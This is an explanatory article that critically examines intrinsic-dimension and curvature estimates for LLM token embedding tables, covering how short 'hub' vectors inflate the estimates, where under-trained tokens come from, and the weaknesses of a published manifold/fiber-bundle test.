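In practice, one sorts the ratios of all $N$ points and sets $F$ to $i/N$ for the $i$-th smallest. The estimated dimension is the slope of a line through the origin, fitted to $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$. For example, if five points have ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.09, 1.16 and 1.35, the largest has $F=1$, which makes $-\log(1-F)$ infinite, so the fit excludes it. The other four have $-\log(1-F)$ equal to 0.223, 0.511, 0.916 and 1.609, and the fitted slope is 10.8.

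Facco and colleagues routinely discard the largest 10 percent of ratios because a few outliers can dominate the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed 20-dimensional distribution, the full fit gave an estimated dimension of 6.05 and the trimmed fit gave 22.16. For points on a rolled-up sheet, both fits gave 2.01.

TwoNN assumes constant density only out to each point's second neighbor, but a single ratio contains very little information, so estimating the dimension around one token requires pooling the ratios of many nearby tokens and assuming they share a dimension. The regression avoids this pooling but assumes constant density out to the far end of its band. How many neighbors to use is still a research question. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding the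 best neighborhood.

The choice matters because noise raises the estimated dimension at short range. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate settled at 2 when they thinned the data to about 1,000 points, but it rose with more points because the neighbors were closer together. With an embedding table, we can run this check only by leaving tokens out, since we can't add more.

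### What the 2024 study measured

Robinson and colleagues applied their regression to every token of three models. They called a token numeric if it contained any numeric character. Each group of three figures below gives the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile.

| Model and tokens | Number | Local dimension | Ricci scalar curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, non-numeric | 48,563 | 384 / 498 / 566 | −107 / −63 / −31.7 |
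| GPT-2, numeric | 1,694 | 10.7 / 15.8 / 22.1 | −4.68 / −2.39 / −1.40 |
| Llemma 7B, non-numeric | 31,972 | 9.44 / 10.5 / 11.2 | −185 / −169 / −153 |
| Llemma 7B, numeric | 44 | 4.92 / 6.84 / 9.07 | −268 / −170 / −154 |
| Mistral 7B, non-numeric | 31,985 | 5.14 / 5.64 / 6.07 | −5,339 / −5,036 / −4,753 |
| Mistral 7B, numeric | 31 | 0.510 / 2.83 / 5.21 | −82,938 / −5,693 / −4,782 |

(The two Mistral rows add up to Llemma's total, 16 tokens too many for Mistral, and the different counts of numeric tokens don't fit the paper's assumption that the two models share a vocabulary.)

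GPT-2's non-numeric tokens also split into two groups. The smaller group has low dimension and consists mostly of whole words, many related to dates and current events. Word fragments become more common as the dimension rises. The volume-growth curves for "#", "$" and another currency symbol consist of fairly straight segments separated by sharp changes of slope, or knees. Robinson and colleagues interpret the knees as boundaries between strata.

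Llemma's plotted curves have no clear knees, so the argument for that model relies on a two-dimensional map of the tokens made with t-SNE, a visualization method designed to keep neighbors together. Along one slice through the map's largest cluster, the estimated dimension is nearly uniform on one side and lower and more variable on the other. The paper concludes that the token spaces of all three models are stratified, with strongly negative curvature on the strata.

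Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, report the same dimensions for GPT-2 and Llemma and state the inference more bluntly. They argue that the token space would be a manifold if its local dimension were constant, and that it must be stratified because the dimension varies. Neither step is justified. The three pages of a book, joined at the spine, have dimension 2 everywhere but don't form a manifold. Separate manifolds of different dimensions would also produce a varying local dimension, and most of GPT-2's numeric tokens do form a cluster of their own.

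Ruling out separate pieces requires showing that the dimension changes within one connected piece. The t-SNE map is weak evidence for that, because t-SNE places points to minimize an overall cost and can separate neighbors or bring distant groups together. Robinson and colleagues instead treat it as a continuous transformation that keeps neighboring tokens close. They acknowledge some of these distortions but consider false connections unlikely.

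The knees are better evidence, because they come from distances in the original space. But the study identifies them by eye and doesn't test whether a manifold could have produced them. A change in density can also bend a curve, and a formal test is needed to tell whether a change in slope is larger than chance would produce. The study's Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check whether two sets of numbers follow the same distribution, show only that the estimates differ between models and between numeric and non-numeric tokens. The paper is therefore unjustified in calling the GPT-2 curves "conclusive proof" that the token space is not a manifold.

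The spread within each group doesn't show that the dimension varies either. If the true dimension were 498 around every token, sampling error alone would give Levina–Bickel estimates an interquartile range of about 160 with 20 neighbors and about 20 with 1,000 neighbors. The reported range for GPT-2's non-numeric tokens is 182, but we can't tell how much of that is noise without knowing the upper end of the band.

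According to the paper, nearly half of the numeric tokens in Llemma and Mistral are isolated from all others, meaning that their local dimension is 0. But then the lower quartile for Llemma would be 0, not 4.92, unless the quartiles leave those tokens out. A slope near 0 also means only that the ball grows without taking in many more tokens, not that the token is alone. For Llemma, the smallest ball in the fit already contains 100 tokens. A token far from all others tends to have a steep curve, because the others all come into range at similar distances.

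The two 2024 papers also connect the geometry with arithmetic, predicting that GPT-2's layers will treat numbers as interchangeable because its numeric tokens lie close together. Dey and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llemma more than 160,000 mathematical questions, and Llemma answered five times as many correctly. However, Llemma has about 7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 125 million, and its developers trained it for mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the embeddings.

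### How little the radius changes in high dimensions

Robinson and colleagues checked their method on circles, spheres, disks and a shape that joins pieces of dimension 1, 2 and 3, and it recovered their dimensions well. A dimension of several hundred is much harder to measure, because the number of tokens limits how far the radius can grow.

If the count grows as $r^d$, the ratio of the distances to the last and the 10th neighbor is

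$$\frac{r_{50{,}257}}{r_{10}}=\left(\frac{50{,}257}{10}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The radius grows by about 84 percent over this range if the true dimension is 14, but by only about 2 percent if it is 389, which is close to the lower quartile for GPT-2's non-numeric tokens. In the second case, the regression estimates a slope from points that all have nearly the same horizontal coordinate.

Small errors in distance can therefore cause large errors in dimension. Suppose one estimates the slope from just the two ends of the range, and the outer distance is 1 percent too long or too short. An estimate of 14 would move to 13.8 or 14.2, while an estimate of 389 would move to about 268 or 719. A slightly uneven density has the same effect, even without noise.

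The estimate is also no longer local at dimension 389, where the 10th nearest token is 98 percent as far away as the farthest one. Any ball large enough to contain ten tokens therefore nearly reaches the edge of the vocabulary. More data would not solve this in practice. Extending the ball to twice the distance of the 10th neighbor would require about 164,000 tokens at dimension 14, which is three times GPT-2's vocabulary, and more than $10^{117}$ at dimension 389. GPT-2's numeric tokens, with a median estimated dimension of 15.8, are much closer to what the method can measure, as are the tokens of Llemma and Mistral.

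### What the curvature figures measure

The curvature estimates are affected more than the dimension estimates because they depend on how far the curve departs from the fitted line. Over a range of 2 percent in $r$, the correction term, which is proportional to $r^2$, changes by about 4 percent and is almost linear in $\log r$. The regression therefore absorbs nearly all of it into the slope and the intercept.

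The formula for $\widehat{\mathrm{Ric}}$ does not specify which radii the mean covers. If it covers the same radii as the fit, a calculation with the exact growth law and a small curvature shows that the method would recover less than a thousandth of the curvature at dimension 14 and less than a billionth at dimension 389. The rest of the estimate would come from noise, uneven density or the neglected higher-order terms. If the mean covers a wider range than the fit, the estimate retains more of the curvature, but also more of any error in the fitted slope.

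Another difficulty is that the volume formula is for distances along the surface, but the study measures straight-line distances between embeddings. On a sphere of radius 1, the area within straight-line distance $r$ of a point is $\pi r^2$, the same as on a flat disk, so the formula gives 0 instead of the true curvature of 2. On a circle of radius 1, it gives $-3/4$ instead of 0. Robinson and colleagues derive both results in their appendix and note that such values need not be Ricci curvature. Negative values in their token measurements therefore do not establish that the strata curve like saddles.

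Uneven density can also look like curvature. Suppose the density in a flat 10-dimensional space rises with the square of the distance from a token and is 1 percent higher at distance 0.1 than at the token. This has the same effect on the count as a curvature of −60, which is close to the median for GPT-2's non-numeric tokens. The estimates vary widely even when sampling is uniform. For points on a flat disk of radius 0.5, where the true curvature is 0, the study's quartiles were −65, 15.7 and 117.

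Comparisons between models need a further adjustment because curvature depends on the unit of length. Multiplying every vector in a table by 10 divides every curvature by 100 without changing the shape. Mistral's median of −5,036 may therefore reflect shorter vectors rather than a space that is more strongly curved than GPT-2's.

### Known biases, and a random table for comparison

Estimators usually give dimensions that are too low when the true dimension is high. Levina and Bickel compared three methods on 1,000 points spread evenly over spheres of up to about 30 dimensions, and all three gave estimates that were too low at the upper end. A regression of log distance on log $k$, which is closely related to the 2024 method, underestimated the most. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator in much higher dimensions and found that the underestimation grows drastically.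 Binnie and colleagues used benchmark shapes with at most 70 dimensions, so an estimator that does well on them may still be inaccurate at 498. They also found that settings tuned to one benchmark often fail on others.

Methods that don't use volume growth have a similar problem. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied the participation ratio, a soft count of the directions in which data vary. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, it is

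$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Under simplifying assumptions, they showed that the usual estimate from $P$ points and $Q$ sampled coordinates satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}}\right]\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma.$$

An embedding has no unobserved coordinates, so the $1/Q$ term is not needed. With 100 neighbors and a true value of 389, the estimate is only about 80. Chun and colleagues derived a correction for small samples and a local version of it. Their correction for noise requires two separate measurements of the same points, which an embedding table can't provide.

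Noise, by contrast, raises estimates. On synthetic data with added noise, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN gave far too high a local dimension. So a high estimate isn't necessarily a lower bound on the true dimension, and there is no general formula for correcting it. Levina and Bickel considered calibrating estimates against simulated data of known dimension, but pointed out that the bias depends on how the points are distributed, so a calibration curve from one distribution doesn't apply to another.

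For comparison, suppose that each of Llemma's 32,016 tokens had 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates. The expected volume-growth curve around a typical token would have a slope of about 300 at the 100th neighbor, far below the true dimension of 4,096 but far above the reported median of 10.5. A low local dimension would explain the gap between 300 and 10.5. A wide spread of vector lengths could also contribute, because it spreads out the distances and flattens the curve.

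For GPT-2, the reported median of 498 is about three times the most that random tokens would give. With 50,257 random tokens in 768 dimensions, the slope would be about 160 at the 10th neighbor and lower at every neighbor beyond it, so a line fitted to the expected curve from there on could not be steeper than about 160. The number of dimensions therefore can't explain the GPT-2 result by itself, and the known downward bias makes it more puzzling. Around most GPT-2 tokens, many other tokens must lie at more nearly equal distances than they would in a random table. The small group of short vectors that Quemy describes could cause this.

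## Checking for short embedding vectors that distort the estimate

If a hub of short vectors causes GPT-2's high local dimension estimates, as Quemy argues, the estimates reflect the lengths of a few vectors rather than the shape of the space around each token.

### How short vectors become the nearest neighbors

Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2, or about 1.41, apart. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the embeddings of unrelated tokens are usually about 1.41 apart if they have length 1. A vector near the origin is only about 1 away from each of them. A token with no closely related tokens therefore has short vectors as its nearest neighbors.

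Those short vectors are also almost equally far from the token. If they have length 0.05 in a 768-dimensional space, their distances from the token typically differ by about 0.05/√768, or 0.002. The second neighbor is then about 1.002 times as far away as the first. Quemy's version of TwoNN divides the number of tokens by the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. The logarithm of 1.002 is about 0.002, so if every token had this ratio, the estimated dimension would be about 500, whatever the true dimension.

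Volume-growth curves have the same weakness. If the number of tokens in a ball rises from 10 to 500 while its radius grows by 1 percent, the slope is log 50/log 1.01, or about 393. That slope reflects a distant cluster and doesn't measure the token's own surroundings.

The hub can displace only neighbors that are farther away than it is. Two tokens of length 1 are less than 1 apart if their cosine similarity is above 0.5, and tokens with relatives that close keep them as nearest neighbors. For Pythia-160M, TwoNN estimates a dimension of 14 on the whole table, 78 on 4,000 random tokens and 161 on 1,000. The estimates are probably so high on small samples because a sample of 1,000 leaves out most tokens' close relatives but still contains five or six of the 281 vectors shorter than half the median length.

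Quemy also tested this condition by adding a hub to an artificial low-dimensional cloud. The typical estimate did not change even when the hub made up a fifth of the points, presumably because the other points had neighbors closer than the hub. The evidence that hubs inflate estimates therefore comes from real embedding tables.

### What happens without the short vectors

Quemy analyzed the input embedding tables of thirteen models, from GPT-2 to 2026 releases such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-27B. Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors in each table, so that they were neither measured nor used as neighbors. For eleven tables, Quemy also tried removing a random tenth, the longest tenth, and the tenth farthest from the average vector. The estimates below use the Levina–Bickel method with five neighbors, combined across tokens by a harmonic mean.

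| Model | Vectors below half the median length | Full table | Shortest tenth removed | Random tenth removed | All vectors normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 281 | 27 | 10 | 29 | 11 |
| Pythia-410M | 278 | 25 | 9.5 | 27 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 279 | 32 | 9.9 | 35 | 10 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 278 | 34 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 379 | 78 | 15 | – | 15 |
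| Pythia-12B | 634 | 122 | 17 | – | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 0 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Gemma-4 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,235 | 25 | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,208 | 63 | 20 | 67 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1,599 | 71 | 18 | 77 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 3,924 | 754 | 74 | 804 | 34 |

In eight of the eleven tables with controls, removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the estimate by 41 to 90 percent. Removing a random tenth raised it by 6 to 10 percent in those tables, so the drop doesn't come from having fewer points.

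Very few short vectors can inflate the estimate. Pythia-160M's table has 27 padding rows, which correspond to no token and only round up the table's size. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors but left these 27 rows in, the estimate stayed at 26 instead of falling to 10. Removing only the padding rows did not change the estimate, since other short vectors still inflated it.

Trimming changed the estimates least for Gemma-4, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5-0.5B, whose embedding tables contain no vectors shorter than half the median length. It had no real effect on the estimate for Gemma-4, whose vectors all have the same length by design, and only a moderate effect on the other two.

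Normalization divides every vector by its length, which moves them all onto a sphere and leaves none near the center. The resulting estimates mostly match those from trimming, but not for GLM-4.7, which has 485 vectors close to zero that all point the same way. Normalization moves these to almost the same point on the sphere, where they form a new hub. Quemy writes that this lowers the estimate, but the reported figure rises from 71 to 90. Trimming before normalizing gives 17. For Qwen 3.8-27B, the estimate is still 62 after removing the shortest fifth of the vectors, compared with 34 after normalization, and Quemy has no explanation for the difference.

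Quemy also cut each table along random directions into cells of at most 800 tokens. After trimming, the median cell's dimension was within about 10 percent of the whole table's. Quemy takes this to mean that every region has the same dimension, which would count against strata of different dimensions. But a few cells could have very different dimensions without affecting the median. GPT-2's 1,694 numeric tokens, for example, would fill only about two of its 64 cells.

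### Whether the dimension grows with model size

Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, used the same five-neighbor estimate on nine Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. The estimate fell from 35 at 14 million parameters to 25 at 410 million, was still 34 at 2.8 billion, then jumped to 78 at 6.9 billion and 122 at 12 billion. They concluded that the dimension grows with model size but remains far below the number of coordinates, and that about 98 percent of the coordinates in the larger models are therefore redundant.

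Quemy reproduced their figures for six of the models and found that most of the growth disappeared after trimming. The trimmed values are about 10 for the four smaller models and 15 and 17 for the two largest, so Quemy's description of them as flat is too strong. Normalization also gives 15 and 17, so differences in length can't explain the remaining growth. The claim about redundancy becomes stronger, since 17 dimensions out of 5,120 coordinates would make 99.7 percent of the coordinates redundant.

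Kataiwa and colleagues also fine-tuned the embedding layer of Pythia-410M with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction of limited rank. Performance was clearly worse when the rank was below 25, their estimate of the embedding table's dimension. But after trimming, the estimate for the same table is 9.5, so the match between the rank threshold and their original estimate may be a coincidence.

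Quemy attributes the jump in the raw figures to the ratio of the first-percentile vector length to the median length. This ratio is 84 to 86 percent in the four smaller models, 79 percent at 6.9 billion parameters and 46 percent at 12 billion. But it is a poor guide to whether a table has a hub. In Pythia-160M, the 281 very short vectors make up only 0.6 percent of the table, so the first percentile falls just outside them. GPT-2 has a lower ratio, 75 percent, but much less inflation. Counting the vectors shorter than half the median works better, as there are none in the three least affected tables and at least 278 in each of the others.

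The width of the table may also contribute. The differences between a token's distances to the short vectors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of coordinates. Going from Pythia-160M's 768 coordinates to Pythia-12B's 5,120 would shrink those differences by a factor of about 2.6, even if the vectors' lengths stayed the same.

### GPT-2's high local dimensions and the published test

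GPT-2's whole-table estimate is a harmonic mean, so high values for individual tokens have little effect on it. Even if 22 percent of tokens had infinitely high estimates, the mean would rise by only 28 percent. Quemy therefore estimated the dimension around each GPT-2 token separately, using 20 neighbors. The median was 52, and 22 percent of the estimates were above 300.

Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median estimate to 24 and left no estimate above 300. The removed vectors had a median estimate of 14, so most of the high estimates belonged to tokens that stayed in the table. The longest vectors had the most inflated estimates, as expected from the geometry. Before trimming, 54 percent of the longest quarter had estimates above 300, compared with 4 percent of the shortest quarter. Normalizing the vectors also gave a median estimate of 24.

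Quemy then took the manifold test that Robinson and colleagues had released and ran it on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. The test estimates one dimension from small balls around a token and another from larger balls. Before trimming, the median at small radii was 507, and 82 percent of tokens were above 300. After trimming, the median was 41 and none were above 300. At larger radii, where the balls reach well past the hub, the median rose slightly from 46 to 57. The number of tokens for which the test formally rejected the manifold hypothesis went from 3 to 2. (The published small-radius median was 389. Quemy attributes the difference to the choice of tokens and to the software's default range of radii.)

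The high estimates are therefore poor evidence that GPT-2's token space has regions of several hundred dimensions, or that its dimension varies widely. Smaller differences between tokens may still be real. Local dimensions vary even after trimming, and Quemy didn't check whether numeric tokens still have lower dimensions than other tokens.

Quemy acknowledges that the rejected tokens remain unexplained. The test checks for changes in a curve's slope, so a token can lose its high estimate and still fail. But 3 and 2 rejections are too few to tell whether the hub affects the result. In the original study, the test rejected 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and at that rate a sample of 4,000 would have about five rejections. It would be much more informative to run the test on all of the roughly 45,000 tokens left after trimming and compare which ones it rejects.

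GPT-2 also fits the proposed mechanism less well than Pythia does. It has no vectors near the origin, and most of its shortest 1 percent are not far below 75 percent of the median length. A vector of length 0.75 at right angles to a token of length 1 is 1.25 away from it, while a vector of length 1 would be 1.41 away. Shorter vectors are still closer, but they don't form the tight central cluster that Quemy's argument assumes. The case that short vectors distort GPT-2's estimate therefore depends on the trimming and normalization results. Quemy reports the control removals only for whole-table estimates.

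Quemy didn't include Llemma 7B or Mistral 7B, so it is still unknown whether hubs distort these models' local dimensions. The study is a preprint by a single author, and no one appears to have published a replication or a reply.

### Where the short vectors come from

Some short vectors belong to tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training, which Land and Bartolo (2024) called under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They arise because developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reuse the GPT-2 tokenizer. Land and Bartolo picked out suspicious vectors and checked whether the model could repeat the tokens when prompted. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary.

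Quemy found 50 of GPT-2's 97 confirmed under-trained tokens among the shortest tenth of its vectors, about five times as many as expected by chance. In Pythia-6.9B, all 36 confirmed tokens were in the shortest tenth, but this overlap is expected because the detector selects candidates by length for that model.

Weight decay can explain the most extreme cases. Many models have untied embeddings, meaning separate input and output tables. If a token never appears in training, its input vector receives no correction from the data, but a standard training setup still shrinks it slightly at every step. After $T$ steps its length is

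$$\|e^{(T)}\|=\|e^{(0)}\|\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, compared this formula with OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data. It had 251 vectors shorter than 0.000001, and none of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens of its training text. All but one of these vectors had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, close to what the formula predicts.

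In a tied table such as GPT-2's, every training step updates every vector. Across 291 open model repositories, Liu and colleagues found that 67 of 190 untied models, but none of the 101 tied ones, had near-zero vectors for tokens that text can produce. This supports Quemy's guess about why the three tied tables (GPT-2, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Gemma-4) have no very short vectors.

However, most of the vectors that Quemy removed were short even though training had updated them. Weight decay alone shrinks a vector without turning it, but the removed vectors in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M had turned nearly 90 degrees from their starting directions, as had the rest of the embedding table. The few very short ones may be untrained.

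In GPT-2, the shortest vectors tend to belong to frequent tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in a tied version of OLMo-1B early in training, where vector length increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased for the most common tokens. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because frequent tokens also tend to have shorter vectors in the untied DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

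### How to check a table

Quemy recommends reporting the estimate before and after removing the shortest tenth, or on normalized vectors, and suggests a histogram of lengths as a cheap first check. The exceptions call for a somewhat longer procedure:

1. Plot the lengths of all the vectors and count those below half the median. Check separately for padding rows, zeros and duplicates. A few dozen very short vectors can be enough to distort the estimate.
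2. Estimate the dimension using the whole table, because a small random sample can make the distortion much worse.
3. Remove the shortest 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent in turn and repeat the estimate each time. Then remove a random tenth for comparison. If only removing short vectors lowers the estimate substantially, the table has a hub.
4. Normalize the full table and estimate again. If the result differs from the trimmed estimate, check whether the short vectors point in the same direction, as in GLM-4.7. If they do, remove them before normalizing.
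5. If the claim is about individual tokens, repeat the trimming and normalization with estimates for each token. GPT-2 shows why this is necessary, since its histogram and whole-table estimate gave little warning of the distortion. For a formal test, also compare which tokens it rejects before and after trimming.

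## Testing a token's neighborhood for manifold and fiber bundle structure

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues judged by eye whether a volume-growth curve had a knee. Their 2025 paper replaces that judgment with a statistical test that gives each token a p-value. The null hypothesis is that the space around the token is smooth and fairly flat.

Robinson and colleagues test two versions of this null. The manifold null requires a single dimension at all the radii tested. The fiber bundle null also allows one dimension at short range and a smaller one at long range. (An earlier version of the paper described three tests, because it counted the fiber bundle test separately at small and larger radii.)

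### From distances to a decision

The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the straight-line distance between every pair of tokens. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, which take up 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.
2. For each token, sort its distances to the other tokens and plot the volume-growth curve.
3. Keep only the radii below an assumed reach for the token space.
4. Find the radii where the slope changes, and estimate the slope on each side.
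5. Calculate a p-value for each change, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis were true.
6. If any change is significant, reject the manifold null at that token. If a significant change is an increase, reject the fiber bundle null as well.

In the earlier version, a change counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.001. The procedure took about 12 hours per model on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, with nearly all of that time spent computing the distances.

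Robinson and colleagues illustrate the rule with three GPT-2 tokens. The curve for "#" has a slope of about 53, with no significant change. The curve for "¢" flattens at a radius of about 3.9, which counts against the manifold null only. The curve for "$" changes slope at 3.8 and again at 4.0. The second change is a steepening, which also counts against the fiber bundle null. However, these examples use a looser threshold than the main results. None of the three tokens has a p-value below 0.001, so none is among the paper's reported rejections.

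If the test rejects at a token, the irregularity can be anywhere in the ball around that token. For "¢", it would be about 3.9 away from the token.

### The theorem behind the rule

The paper defines a fiber bundle as a manifold $T$, possibly with boundary, together with a smooth map from $T$ onto a manifold $S$ of the same or lower dimension, called the base. At every point of $T$, the map's matrix of derivatives must have rank equal to the dimension of $S$, so every direction in the base is the image of some direction in $T$. The points of $T$ that map to the same point of $S$ form a fiber. For a long strip of paper, the base can be a line along its length, and each fiber is a short segment across its width.

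Robinson and colleagues suggest thinking of the base as signal and the fibers as noise. A fiber bundle can describe the space if and only if the noise has the same number of dimensions around every token.

Every manifold is a fiber bundle over itself, with single points as fibers, so rejecting the fiber bundle null hypothesis also means rejecting the manifold null. The converse fails because the fiber bundle null allows boundaries, which the manifold null rules out.

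Theorem 1 assumes that $T$ is compact, has finite volume and sits smoothly in the embedding space with reach $\tau$. It then asserts that each token $\psi$ has a radius $\rho(\psi)$, between 0 and $\tau$, such that the volume of $T$ inside the ball of radius $r$ around $\psi$ is

$$
\operatorname{vol}(B_r(\psi))=
\begin{cases}
O\left(r^{\dim T}\right) & \text{if } 0\le r\le\rho(\psi),\\[4pt]
\operatorname{vol}(B_{\rho(\psi)}(\psi))+O\left((r-\rho(\psi))^{\dim S}\right) & \text{if } r\ge\rho(\psi),
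\end{cases}
$$

for small $r$. Robinson and colleagues take logarithms and conclude that the curve consists of straight pieces, with slope $\dim T$ at small radii and the lower slope $\dim S$ at larger ones. On this reading, the slope around a token in a fiber bundle can fall but never rise, which is the basis for the decision rule.

The reach matters because a ball with a radius larger than the reach can include a different part of the same surface. Suppose a flat sheet folds back so that two stretches run parallel, 2 apart. Around a token on one stretch, the slope is 2 until the ball touches the other stretch at radius 2, where the slope jumps to 4 even though the sheet has no singular point. The sheet's reach is at most 1, so a test that stops at the reach ends before the jump.

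### A strip, and a disk with a wire

The paper's own example is the strip. Suppose it extends 1 to each side of its midline and is very long, with tokens spread evenly over it. Around a token on the midline, a disk of radius up to 1 lies entirely inside the strip and has area $\pi r^2$, so the slope is 2. A larger disk sticks out on both sides, and the area inside the strip is

$$
A(r)=2\sqrt{r^2-1}+2r^2\arcsin(1/r).
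$$

The slope on logarithmic axes is $rA'(r)/A(r)$, which falls steeply just past radius 1 and then approaches 1. Robinson and colleagues also scattered random points over a strip, and the point counts followed the theoretical curve.

With enough tokens, the test rejects the manifold null at points on the strip's midline, but not the fiber bundle null. The strip's edges cause this rejection. The strip is flat, has no singular point in its interior, and has infinite reach because every point in the plane has a unique closest point on it. A rejection of the manifold null alone can therefore occur simply because the ball has reached a boundary.

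The slope behaves differently if a wire is attached to the rim of a disk. Suppose the disk is so large that its rim is nearly straight near the joint, and that there is one token per unit of length on the wire and one per unit of area on the disk. (Multiplying both densities by 1,000 would not change the slopes.) Around a token on the wire at distance 1 from the joint, the expected count is $2r$ up to radius 1. Beyond that, it is

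$$
N(r)=r+1+r^2\arccos(1/r)-\sqrt{r^2-1},
$$

where $r+1$ counts tokens on the wire and the remaining terms count tokens on the disk. The slope starts at 1, rises slightly above 2 and then settles at 2. With enough tokens, the test rejects both nulls.

| Radius | Slope in the strip, token on the midline | Slope in the strip, token halfway to one edge | Slope on the disk with a wire, token on the wire |
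|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.66 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 2.08 |

### Whether the slope has to fall

The strip is a counterexample to the rule. For a point halfway between the midline and an edge, the slope falls from 2 to 1.64, then climbs to 1.72 before dropping toward 1. The disk around the point crosses the nearer edge at radius 0.5 and the farther edge at radius 1.5. Between these radii, the strip looks increasingly like a half-plane, for which the slope would return to 2. On their poster for the paper, Robinson and colleagues draw the strip's curve with one sharp and one subtle corner but label only the slopes 2 and 1.

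Curvature can also raise the slope, even below the reach. On a circle of radius 1, which has reach 1, the slope rises from 1 at very small radii to 1.10 at radius 1. The straight-line distance between two points on the circle is shorter than the arc between them, so the arc length inside the ball grows at an increasing rate as the ball's radius increases.

These increases are small, and a test would need many neighbors to detect them, but they show that the rule doesn't follow from the assumptions. The theorem's notation explains why. A volume is $O(r^2)$ if it is at most some constant times $r^2$ when $r$ is small, so a volume that grows as $r^5$ is also $O(r^2)$, and its slope is 5. For a smooth manifold with smooth positive density, the slope does approach the manifold's dimension as the radius shrinks to zero. But this result doesn't specify how small the radius has to be, and a finite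 vocabulary has no tokens at arbitrarily small distances.

The formula for larger radii is also wrong, as a flat slab shows. A slab that extends 1 above and below its middle plane has dimension 3 and a base of dimension 2. For a ball of radius $r$ centered on the middle plane, the volume inside the slab is $\tfrac43\pi r^3$ up to radius 1 and $2\pi(r^2-\tfrac13)$ beyond it. Just past radius 1, this volume grows by about $4\pi(r-1)$. Under the theorem, it could grow by only some constant times $(r-1)^2$, which is far smaller when $r$ is close to 1. The decision rule still gives the right answer for the slab, because the slope does fall from 3 toward 2.

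The proof defines $\rho(\psi)$ as the radius of the largest ball around $\psi$ that lies within the token space. That works for the strip, which has two dimensions and lies in a plane. In Llemma 7B's embedding space, a ball has 4,096 dimensions, so it fits inside the token space only if the token space also has 4,096 dimensions. If the token space has fewer, $\rho(\psi)$ is 0 and the small-radius case applies to no radius. Defining $\rho$ by the distance to the boundary of $T$ might repair this step, but it would not turn the upper limits into slopes.

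A falling slope is therefore reasonable to expect for simple shapes with evenly spread tokens, but the theorem does not establish it for every fiber bundle.

### How uneven density can imitate a singular point

A much larger increase can occur on a straight line. Suppose there is one token per unit of length up to distance 1 from the chosen token, on both sides, and 100 per unit of length beyond that. The expected count is

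$$
N(r)=
\begin{cases}
2r & \text{if } r\le 1,\\
2+200(r-1) & \text{if } r>1.
\end{cases}
$$

Just past radius 1, the slope jumps from 1 to 100. It falls to about 10 at radius 1.1 and about 2 at radius 2, then approaches 1 as the radius grows. A test with enough tokens would reject both null hypotheses, even though the line is a manifold with infinite reach and a change in density doesn't create a singular point.

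This example also satisfies the theorem's upper limit. The count never exceeds $200r$, so it is $O(r)$, as it should be for a space of dimension 1. The sudden jump in density isn't essential either. If the density rose smoothly over a short distance, the slope would still rise sharply, and the line would meet the theorem's assumptions about smoothness. (To meet the compactness assumption, the line can end far outside the tested radii.)

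In general, if $\bar f(r)$ is the mean density inside the ball and the surface is flat with no edge in range, the slope is

$$
\frac{d\log N}{d\log r}=d+\frac{d\log\bar f}{d\log r}.
$$

If the radii span a narrow range, even a slight change in density can therefore have a large effect on the slope. The curves for the three GPT-2 tokens run from a radius of about 3.6 to 4.0. Doubling the mean density over that range would add $\log 2/\log(4.0/3.6)$, or about 6.6, to the average slope, whatever the dimension. A group of tokens with related meanings could easily be twice as dense as its surroundings, and a hub of short vectors is an extreme case of such uneven density.

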